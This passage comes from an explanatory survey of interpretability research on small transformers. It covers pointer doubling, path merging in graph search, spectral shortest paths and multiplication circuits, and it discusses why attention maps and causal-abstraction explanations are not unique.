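| After four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 |

Each of the last two rows follows from the row above it. Position 10 stores a one-hop pointer to position 8, so it reads position 8 and copies the pointer stored there, which is 7. It then reads position 7 and copies the two-hop pointer stored there, which is 4. Every position does this at the same time, so the number of hops doubles with each layer.

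Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one head per layer can carry out this procedure. In the first layer, each position copies the letter to its left. In the second, each position makes one hop by finding the latest position whose left neighbour matches its own letter. Each later layer doubles the number of hops a pointer covers. If k is not a power of 2, each position keeps a second pointer that makes only some of the jumps (for k = 6, those of two and four hops). The total is ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so 16 hops take six layers, whereas one hop per layer would take 17. Sanford and colleagues also show that, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, transformers of limited width need a depth that grows with log k.

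### Comparing trained maps with a proof

Sanford and colleagues started with a proof and then checked whether trained models resembled it, whereas for the zeta map the attention patterns came before the proof. They trained models with two to six layers and four heads per layer on random strings over four letters, with k from 0 to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, from one hop with two layers to 16 hops with six. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding a layer.

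In the six-layer model, they plotted one or more heads from each layer for a single string with k = 16. The first-layer head attends to the previous position, as in the construction. The later layers compare as follows:

| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops to the position read, trained model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Hops to the position read, construction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
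| Hops stored afterwards, construction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Sanford and colleagues describe the construction's maps using the numbers in the last row, which makes the match look worse than it is. In their proof, each layer reads from the position given by the pointer it already has, so the maps lag one layer behind the stored pointers. The only remaining difference is in layer 5, where reading a position three hops away can give a pointer of at most seven hops. So if the model does double its pointers, another head in layer 5 must supply the eight-hop pointer that layer 6 uses.

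They also scored every head against every number of hops, averaging over ten strings. If A is the attention map and B is a table with a 1 wherever the hops lead and 0 elsewhere, the score is

‖A∘B‖² / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ∘ multiplies the tables entry by entry and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A perfect match scores 1. A head that always gives 90% of its attention to the right position and 10% to one other scores about 0.89.

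The four-layer model could do the task when k was 4, and many of its heads closely matched one or two hops. When k was 16, it got 61% of the letters wrong, and no head beyond the second layer had a strong match. A head's role can also depend on the input. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model matched one, three, five or seven hops, depending on k.

The amount of training data affected the algorithm too. A six-layer model trained on only 1,000 strings seemed to solve k = 3 by making one hop in each of its last three layers, without doubling.

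All of this evidence comes from attention maps, and Sanford and colleagues call the comparison for the single string "not conclusive". Patching could test directly whether the model doubles pointers. In the example above, one could replace the vector at position 7 before the fourth layer with the one from a string that has the same letter there but a different two-hop pointer. If the model doubles pointers, its answer at position 10 should change to the letter at the new pointer's destination.

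### Sets of reachable vertices

In the k-hop task, a single pointer is enough because each position has at most one successor, but a vertex in a graph can have several. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The input lists the edges in random order and gives a start and a goal vertex, and the model must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The main model has six layers with one head each and was trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices.

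In ordinary random graphs, a search of one or two steps is usually enough, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to search further. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed graphs that required short and long searches equally often and ruled out simple shortcuts. A model trained on these graphs was nearly perfect on new graphs of every kind they tested.

They hypothesised that the transformer uses an algorithm they call path merging. Each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it. In every layer, each vertex reads a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own.

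Suppose the graph consists of two chains that leave vertex 1, namely 1→2→3→4→5→6 and 1→7→8→9→10→11. The start is 1 and the goal is 6.

| Vertex | Set after layer 1 | Set after layer 2 | Set after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 |

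The sets cover one step after the first layer, two after the second, and four after the third. The goal is then in the set of vertex 2 but not in that of vertex 7, so the answer is 2. A model could equally well work backwards and store, for each vertex, the vertices that can reach it.

In the third layer, vertex 2 attends to vertex 4, although no edge connects them. A reader can't explain this from that layer's attention map alone, because it depends on vertex 2 already having 4 in its set.

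### Tracing the computation

Saparov and colleagues developed a method for reconstructing these links. It treats each attention weight as a possible operation, in which one position copies from another, and traces one input at a time:

1. Run the model and save its attention weights and internal vectors.
2. In the last layer, change each weight in the final position's row. Set it to 0, then separately raise it to the largest weight in the row and rescale the row. If either change lowers the score of the model's answer by more than a threshold, mark the operation as important.
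3. Do the same in the earlier layers. Mark an operation if changing it affects the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
4. For each important operation, find out why the head attends there. Replace one vertex number in the input with an unused one, or erase one position's label, and keep the earlier attention maps fixed. If the match between query and key changes, the head depends on that piece of information.
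5. Start at the first layer, where each position holds only its own token and position. Accept an operation if both positions already hold everything it depends on, and credit the receiving position with the combined information. Repeat this for each layer, then drop operations that do not lead to the output.

Saparov and colleagues included raising a weight in steps 2 and 3 because they found layers where a position attended strongly to every other position except one, and that one carried the information. Someone reading the attention map would have looked at the bright columns and missed that position.

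They applied the method to 2,000 inputs that the model had not seen in training. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges led to the output from every vertex on the path between start and goal. They report that path merging explains almost all examples for the trained models. The method did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it does not find it everywhere.

This is stronger evidence than a match between maps, because it uses interventions and links each layer to the next. But step 5 assumes that a position holds the combined information after a merge, and the method checks this only where a later head depends on it. Saparov and colleagues also discarded operations that did not fit the algorithm and report no test in which the model keeps only the accepted ones. They acknowledge that the model may use other algorithms or shortcuts at the same time on some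 inputs.

The trained models also merge less efficiently than the algorithm allows. In the third layer of the example, vertex 2 could read from vertex 3 instead of vertex 4 and reach only vertex 5. Many of the models' merges were of this kind. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not push the models to merge more efficiently, since they had more layers than they needed. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also do searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones. It should have been able to search further if it had always merged the largest sets.

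The method requires a lot of analysis. A six-layer model with 128 input tokens and one head per layer has 98,304 attention weights for every input. The method produces a separate trace for each input, and the researchers still have to work out for themselves which algorithm the traces share.

### Larger graphs

Even when a transformer has enough layers to run an algorithm, training may be unlikely to find it. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of increasing maximum size, with 14 seeds for each size. As the maximum size grew, the share of seeds that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training graphs fell towards zero. They also trained larger models on graphs with up to 31 vertices, but model size had no clear effect on how much training the models needed to solve the task.

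Letting the model write out intermediate steps did not remove the difficulty. A three-layer model learned to predict the next move of a depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backtracks, but struggled as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search, though they concede that much larger models might behave differently. Their traces cover the successful models and do not show why models trained from other random seeds failed.

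### Shortest paths from edge coordinates

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs with up to ten vertices. The models reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs not in the training data, although path merging with two layers could look only about two steps ahead. One-layer models could not learn the task.

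The input lists the edges with a marker after each one. In the second layer, one head attends to the markers of edges at the current vertex, and another attends to the markers of edges at the target. In the four-head model, the first of these heads gave edges at the current vertex an average weight of 0.75 and other edges 0.03, with weights scaled so that the largest in each example is 1. The attention maps show which edges the model attends to, but not how it selects among them.

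To find the answer, Cohen and colleagues compared the vectors at the markers after the first layer with a standard way of giving coordinates to the parts of a graph. This method first builds the line graph, which has a vertex for every edge of the original graph and connects two vertices if their edges share an endpoint. It then forms the line graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where i and j are connected, and 0 elsewhere. Here dᵢ is the number of connections of i. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns one number to every edge of the original graph. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues above 0 tend to give nearby edges similar numbers, so they can serve as coordinates.

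This suggested an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it measures the distance from every edge at the current vertex to every edge at the target, finds the closest pair, and moves along the edge at the current vertex. On a ring of seven vertices, the first two coordinates place the edges at the corners of a regular heptagon. To get from 1 to 4, the algorithm compares these distances (for a heptagon of radius 1):

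| | Edge 3–4 | Edge 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge 1–2 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| Edge 1–7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Edge 1–2 has the shortest distance, so the path goes to 2. From there, edge 2–3 is only 0.87 from edge 3–4, and the path continues through 3 to 4.

Unlike the scaffolding map, this algorithm is only approximate. Cohen and colleagues report that it found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, close to the model's own accuracy. However, they used one eigenvector for about 80% of the graphs and more for the others, apparently choosing whatever number gave the right path for each graph. If so, 99.32% is the share of cases in which some number of eigenvectors works, which is easier to achieve than the same accuracy with a number fixed in advance.

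In the four-head model, the distances between the model's edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the spectral coordinates. This supports the view that the first layer arranges edges by how close they are. It is weaker evidence for the Laplacian in particular, because the number of steps between two edges is also small for near edges and large for far ones, and Cohen and colleagues do not report a comparison with step counts.

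They also predicted that the model would need vectors with more than 45 entries, because a graph with ten vertices has up to 45 edges. Models with 64 entries learned the task, and a model with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. But any method that keeps separate information about every edge would lead to the same prediction. A better test would be to check whether the model and the algorithm fail on the same graphs, or to move an edge's vector closer to the target's edges and see whether the model then chooses that edge.

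### Partial products in multiplication

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let rₖ be the carry from column k, with r₋₁ = 0. For factors with digits aᵢ and bⱼ, the digit cₖ of the product follows from a running sum:

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁
cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋

For 4321 × 8765, the running sum for column 2 is 3·5 + 2·6 + 1·7 + 1 = 35, so c₂ is 5 and the carry is 3.

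*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares two small transformers, each with two layers of four heads, on products of four-digit numbers. The one trained only on questions and answers got about 1% of the products right. The other reached 100% after training that began with the intermediate steps written out, which the researchers removed a few tokens at a time until only the answer was left.

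In the successful model, the maps form a tree. First-layer heads attend to pairs of digits at various positions, and second-layer heads later collect what is stored there. When the model predicts c₂, the second layer attends to these positions among others:

| Position read by the second layer | Digit pairs read there by the first layer | Products for 4321 × 8765 |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 15 |
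| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ | 12; 7 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ | 10; 6 |

The first three products belong to column 2, and the last two are needed for the carry. The positions b₀, b₂ and c₀ mainly serve as storage, although the second-layer map alone would suggest that c₂ depends on them. Bai and colleagues are unsure where the model gets the remaining product, a₀b₀, which has only a small effect on c₂.

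Bai and colleagues describe the first layer as storing partial products, but the attention maps show only that it collects the right pairs. As in modular addition, a head whose attention weights stay the same for all digits can only add, so a later step would have to turn the sum into a product. Their probe predicted the running sum ĉₖ much better in the successful model than in the other one. They do not report probes for the individual products, so it is unclear where the multiplication happens.

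Changing one input digit at a time confirmed that the successful model's answers respond to the digits they should depend on, while the other model missed many of these dependencies for the middle digits. This shows that information from the input digits reaches the successful model's answers, but it doesn't show that the information travels along the tree. Masking the first layer's attention to a₁ and b₁ at position b₂ would test one branch, but Bai and colleagues report no such ablation.

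Their analysis led them to add a second training goal, predicting ĉₖ from two of the second-layer heads. The same small design then learned multiplication with 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. Its attention maps contain a similar tree, but also a head that attends to all the necessary digits at once. The experiment supports the idea that the first model failed because it lacked the running sum. It provides less evidence about the tree, since the second model may not depend on one.

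*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently require combining distant digits. Wei arranges the products of two binary numbers' digits in a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. A network with 321 parameters updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, moving the products diagonally into one column and passing the carries along. Trained on numbers of two to six bits, it made no errors in tests with up to 4,096 bits. A transformer given the same grid learned the individual steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

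Wei's result shows how much the necessary steps depend on the notation and on whether a network can apply the same rule repeatedly. However, the grid already contains every product of two bits, so Wei's network does not have to find the pairs that Bai and colleagues' model collects through attention.

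## Why neither the attention pattern nor the explanation is unique

In Bai and colleagues' study, the two transformers that learned multiplication had similar but not identical attention maps. For some tasks, the maps of equally accurate models differ much more, so a map may depend as much on the training run as on the task. Even a single trained model can be hard to explain, because conflicting algorithms can pass the usual tests as explanations of it.

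### Brackets that cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied words made of balanced brackets. With one type of bracket, these are Dyck words, where 1 opens and 0 closes. With several types, each closing bracket must also match the type of the last bracket still open, so [()] is a word and [(]) is not. A bracket's depth is defined like the level in a Dyck word, counting brackets of all types, and is at most D. The model reads the beginning of a word and predicts the next bracket.

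A program would match brackets with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. The corresponding attention map puts the weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such maps in trained transformers and proved that a transformer can work this way.

Wen and colleagues asked which other maps would do. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer keeps only each bracket's type and depth. Let s(x, o) be the score, before the softmax, that a bracket x in the second layer gives to an opening bracket o, and let c be the closing bracket that matches o. The balance condition is

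s(x, o) − s(x, c) = s(y, o) − s(y, c)

for every matching pair o, c and all closing brackets x and y of depth at least 1. In other words, the ratio between the attention weights on o and c must not depend on which closing bracket is attending.

Under mild assumptions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must meet this condition:

1. Take the beginning of a word that ends in a closing bracket, and insert β copies of a matching pair. The correct prediction stays the same, because matched brackets don't affect what comes next.
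2. The attention output is now proportional to v + βu, where u is the combined contribution of one pair. The model rescales this vector to a fixed length, so only its direction matters.
3. If u were not zero, the direction would approach that of u as β grows, whatever brackets were still open. The model could no longer tell which bracket to close, so u must be zero.
4. The contributions of o and c therefore cancel. This fixes the ratio of their weights as the inverse ratio of the lengths of their values, which do not depend on the attending bracket.

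Conversely, if the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, some choice of values and a large enough MLP solves the task. Two very different maps can therefore lead to the same prediction. In the beginning [()(), let y be the value of the square bracket and x the value of each opening round bracket:

| Position read | Start marker | [ | ( | ) | ( | ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
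| Weights, first model | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | |
| Values, first model | 0 | y | x | −x | x | −x | y/6 |
| Weights, second model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Values, second model | 0 | y | x | −3x | x | −3x | y/10 |

After rescaling, both sums are the same vector, and the only closing bracket that can come next is ]. The second map seems to single out the opening round brackets, which are irrelevant to the answer. Unlike the alternative weights within a fixed head, these maps belong to different models, each with its own values.

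Many attention patterns satisfy the balance condition. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, there are 16 combinations of bracket and depth to attend to, and six closing combinations of depth at least 1 that can attend to them. This gives 96 scores if the start marker's score is fixed at 0. The condition imposes 40 independent equations on them, so 56 scores can still vary freely. Uniform attention is one solution, since all its scores are equal. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate the language at any length, and the uniform-attention models they trained were more than 99% accurate.

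They also proved an approximate version for models that are only nearly optimal, in which the leftover contribution of a matched pair shrinks in proportion to 1/N for words of length N. However, the loss must be extremely small for this theorem to apply. With two equally likely types, a maximum depth of 4 and an even chance of opening or closing, it must be below 10⁻³⁹ even at the shortest length the theorem covers. The theorem therefore has little bearing on real models, which have to be trained and examined.

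### Maps from trained bracket models

Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and 50-dimensional vectors on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack. The maps changed with the seed, the learning rate and the position encoding.

To measure the differences between seeds, Wen and colleagues took the squared difference between two maps, entry by entry, and added up the results. They averaged this over models from 40 seeds, all reading the same 16 brackets:

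| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Trained, with position vectors | 2.20 |
| Trained, without position vectors | 2.27 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |
| Trained, with a fixed first layer that gives only type and depth | 0.24 |

The trained maps are nearly as far apart as random ones, but the totals do not show how the differences are spread across rows. If two models put all their attention on different positions in one row, that row contributes 2. A total of 2.20 could therefore come mostly from one such row or from small differences in all of them. The last line of the table also shows that training can produce similar solutions even when many different ones are possible. With the first layer fixed, the balance condition allows just as much freedom, but the trained maps varied little.

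How well a model satisfied the balance condition was more informative about its accuracy than whether its attention map looked like a stack. Wen and colleagues tested models with a fixed first layer on words of 400 to 500 brackets. Models in which matched pairs cancelled poorly tended to be less accurate. Adding a training penalty for any change in the predictions when balanced brackets were put in front of a word improved both the cancellation and the accuracy on long words. Whether a pair cancels depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so it cannot be determined from the attention maps alone.

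An attention map that is easy to read can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy bracket words, and it reached more than 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, but copying requires no attention because each position already holds its own token in the residual stream.

### Pruning a random transformer

Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about weight matrices. They start with a transformer that has random weights and four times as many layers as a given target transformer. If it is also wide enough, then with high probability it can be pruned, by setting some of its weights to zero, so that it closely approximates the target. Half of its layers then approximate the target's computation, and the other half just pass on their input.

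The layers that only pass on their input can be anywhere in the network. For any matrix in the random transformer and any two targets that do completely different things, there are two prunings, one for each target, that leave that matrix exactly the same. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which task the network performs.

This proves that such networks exist, but it does not predict what training will produce, and the shared matrix may be in a layer that does nothing interesting. The result counts against interpreting one matrix in isolation, but Wen and colleagues say that it does not conflict with work that traces the whole circuit of a particular model.

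### Why the zeta map's attention was easier to read

The cross-attention in Huang and colleagues' zeta map model was clear enough to suggest an algorithm. Neither the model's small size nor its single head can by itself explain the contrast with the bracket models, which also had one head per layer and used shorter vectors (50 numbers instead of 128).

The difference between the tasks may matter more. To close a bracket, a model needs only the type of the last open one, which it can get from a sum over all positions because matched pairs cancel. The zeta map model has to write 26 letters in the right order. With uniform cross-attention, its decoder would collect the same vector from the input at every step, and an MLP with 256 neurons would have to compute each letter from that vector and the previous output. Wen and colleagues' general construction has a six-layer MLP after the attention.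 For the zeta map model, attending to different positions at different steps is probably easier to learn. Training it with cross-attention fixed to uniform would test this explanation.

The choice of model may be another reason. Huang and colleagues tried many designs and then interpreted the smallest, so the maps they describe come from that one model. They acknowledge that even small models may learn different internal solutions from different seeds, but for their repeated runs they report accuracy and do not compare the maps. It is therefore unclear whether the triangular pattern is typical of the task or happened to appear in this model. Training the same model from 40 seeds and measuring how much the cross-attention maps differ would help settle this.

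The two teams also judged their maps differently. Wen and colleagues compared theirs with a pattern they had specified in advance, while Huang and colleagues looked at the maps first and then devised a procedure to fit them. Huang and colleagues took their model's empty columns as evidence against a sweep, so if they had accepted only the known sweep map, they would have counted the model as a failure. Some of the bracket maps might likewise fit a procedure that nobody has thought of. In a talk in March 2026, Huang cited the bracket models as evidence that transformers do not reliably rediscover known algorithms.

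### Counting explanations for XOR

Even when we know a fixed model's weights and internal values exactly, its explanation may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. These networks have only layers of neurons, with no attention, and compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

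To explain a network, researchers can first find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then interpret its neurons. Or they can start with an algorithm and look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

XOR has several formulas, including these two:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they predict different results for patching. If the original input is (0, 0) and the donor is (1, 1), then a OR b in the first formula is 0 for the original and 1 for the donor, so patching it changes the answer from 0 to 1. In the second formula, both intermediate values are 0 for either input, so patching one of them leaves the answer at 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such patches after which the network gives the answer the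 algorithm predicts.

It might seem that at most one of the formulas could score 100%. But researchers can choose different neurons for each formula, so patching one group of neurons may have the effects that the first formula predicts, while patching another group has those that the second predicts. Méloux and colleagues found exactly this kind of ambiguity in an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons:

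| Explanations that passed | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Ways of assigning logic gates to the neurons of these circuits | 45,543 |
| Ways of matching one of two chosen algorithms to the network with 100% interchange accuracy | 159 |

The 159 matches include some for each algorithm, and 56 different XOR formulas were available for a network of this depth.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

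The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm separately for each set of neurons, and two circuits may differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the small random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A harder task may therefore reduce the number of explanations, but not necessarily to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

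Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by its simplicity either, and they ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected merely because it has one more neuron.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

The theory behind these patching tests is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that whether this holds always depends on an alignment, a choice of which of the network's internal values correspond to which of the algorithm's variables. Inspecting the weights can't replace finding an alignment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of a trained network whose weights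 don't show whether it implements a given algorithm.

Some alignments between a network and an algorithm are uninformative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit is an interpretation of itself. An alignment can also be so complicated that it, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm's computation.

A variable need not have neurons of its own, so researchers apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to all the values in a layer. They replace some of the resulting coordinates with the corresponding ones from a donor input, apply the inverse of φ, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains φ to maximize interchange accuracy. Usually φ is a rotation.

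In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. They assume that the inputs can be listed one by one, different inputs never produce the same values in a layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

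Roughly, the matching works like a lookup table. Since a layer's values identify the input, φ can write the algorithm's intermediate values for that input into the new coordinates. After a replacement, the coordinates describe a mixture of two inputs. The inverse of φ can determine the answer by sending each mixture to internal values that the rest of the network turns into the output the algorithm requires. Such values exist because every output is reachable.

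Sutter and colleagues show experimentally that training can also find flexible maps. They tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model must name the recipient, and the proposed algorithm does this by checking the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task. With a flexible φ, however, the algorithm matched models of every size, and the interchange accuracy was close to 100% even when the models' weights were random. An untrained model cannot be following this algorithm, so φ itself must have learned the task.

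The flexible maps did much worse on names that were not in their own training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some of these false matches, though the theorem does not rule them out.

### Restricting the alignment map

One remedy is to allow only simple alignment maps, such as linear ones, but restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy for the largest language model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the match reflected the model's own computation. In some cases, however, interchange accuracy exceeded the model's own accuracy even with a linear map.

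Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can fail in another way. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's answers. Let g be its value, and let s be the value that determines the verb, which is plural when s is positive. A 45-degree rotation replaces g and s with g + s and g − s, up to a constant factor:

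| Subject | g | s | g + s | g − s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| man, with g + s from woman | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The rotation has joined a value that the model never uses to one that it does, so patching g + s changes the verb and makes it look as if the model used the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, and report finding such features with linear maps in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore not enough even when the map is linear. Darade and Thorat's patches in the digit model avoid this particular problem because they exchanged whole keys and values instead of coordinates trained to give the desired result.

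### Seeds, errors and proofs

Comparing models trained from different seeds can help separate what a task requires from what happened in one training run. In Konda's 50 elliptic-curve models, for instance, nearly every first-layer head preferred prime positions, so that preference was not specific to one seed. But a sufficiently flexible alignment map would match all 50 models to a false algorithm as easily as it would match one model. Researchers therefore also need to try the same map on untrained networks, as they do with probes.

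An explanation is more convincing if it predicts where a model goes wrong. All correct algorithms give the same answers, but their approximate versions can fail on different inputs. For example, the pizza method of modular addition should have trouble when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. In the bracket models, poor cancellation predicted low accuracy on long words. The zeta map model makes too few errors on its usual inputs for this kind of test, but it makes some when the decoder cannot read the up-steps. An explanation of the model should predict which words it gets wrong in that case.

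Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation can be good enough without being unique if it predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, an engineer repairing a model could accept either of two explanations if both lead to the same successful repair.

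A mathematician who has a proof can ignore the model altogether. Huang takes this view of the scaffolding map. Konda's weighted sum of traces has no such proof, so the claim that the models use it has to rest on evidence from the models.

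## Turning a trained transformer into a program

Huang, Jackson and Lee found the scaffolding map by printing attention maps, noticing a pattern and working out a procedure by hand. Other researchers have tried to automate this process or make it easier. Some translate an ordinary transformer's weights into a program and then shorten the program. Others restrict the transformer so that its attention is easier to read, but the restricted model may no longer work like an ordinary one.

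### A language that mirrors attention

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value per input position. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, much as queries and keys determine attention weights. "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of a variable over the positions selected for it, as an attention head does with its values. Other operations act on each position separately, like an MLP.

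The following program copies a list in which no symbol occurs twice:

```
s1       = select(query = position, key = position, key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(s1, token)
s2       = select(query = token, key = previous, key == query)
next     = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines store at each position the symbol to its left. The last two find the position whose left neighbour is the current symbol, and copy the symbol there. Suppose the list is 7, 2, 9 and the transformer has copied only the 7 so far:

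| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start marker | 7 | 2 | 9 | separator | 7 |
| Value of "previous" | – | start marker | 7 | 2 | 9 | separator |

Position 6 holds a 7, and only position 3 has a 7 to its left, so the next symbol is 2. A complete program also needs a rule that makes the separator select the position after the start marker, and a rule for ending the copy. Sanford and colleagues' construction for the k-hop task begins with the same two steps.

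A program like this works for lists of any length, whereas an attention map shows attention on only one input. Translating a program into weights is easier than the reverse. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformers whose algorithm is known in advance.

### From weights to a very long program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the zeta map model) recovers programs from transformers trained in the usual way. The method first translates the whole transformer into a program, then removes the unnecessary parts. Its version of RASP uses softmax weights instead of yes-or-no selection, so it can express any attention pattern.

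The translation starts with two variables. At position i, let tᵢ be a list with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for every other token, and let pᵢ do the same for the position number. If E and P are the tables of token and position vectors, the residual stream starts as Etᵢ + Ppᵢ. Let M be the product of a head's query and key matrices. Its score for position i reading position j is then

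(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ M (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

which splits into four terms, one for each pairing of token or position with token or position. Each term becomes a select operation. The one for two tokens uses the matrix EᵀME, which has a row and a column for every token and lists how strongly each token attends to each other one. The hidden dimensions of the residual stream, which usually have no meaning individually, disappear from the program.

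Each head then produces two new variables, a weighted average of the tokens it reads and a weighted average of their positions. A head in the next layer needs a select operation for every pair of existing variables, so the program grows very quickly. The program has 56 lines for a model with one layer of four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a model with four such layers.

Between its steps, a transformer rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself (layer normalisation). The translation is exact as long as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues can replace this rescaling with a fixed linear map without noticeably changing the outputs. They train the replacement and check whether the model still gives the same answers.

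### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, the researchers attach a trainable gate to each connection. Training rewards closed gates and penalises any change in the model's predictions. Training begins with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out all 16 million. They then try to replace each remaining MLP and matrix with a simple operation from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If no operation in the library works, a person has to interpret the learned table.

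Success is measured by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%, so it may still disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. They call such a program causally faithful, but match accuracy compares only outputs, and a quite different algorithm could produce the same ones. The program's structure is better evidence of faithfulness, because the program consists of connections the model already had and each library operation has to do the job of one particular part.

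### Which models gave a program

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and binary addition, and 17 formal languages. For the formal languages, the model had to predict which symbols could come next. Training inputs had at most 50 symbols, and test inputs had up to 150. Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, so the team expected to find programs mainly in models that did so.

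| | Tasks | Best model still at least 90% accurate on lengths 101–150 | Program recovered from these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method recovered no program for the other six tasks, which include parity and addition. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines. These lines average the tokens over all positions with equal weights, use each symbol's resulting share as its score, and predict the symbol with the highest score. For copying without repetition, the method found the program above, and all of its operations came from the library.

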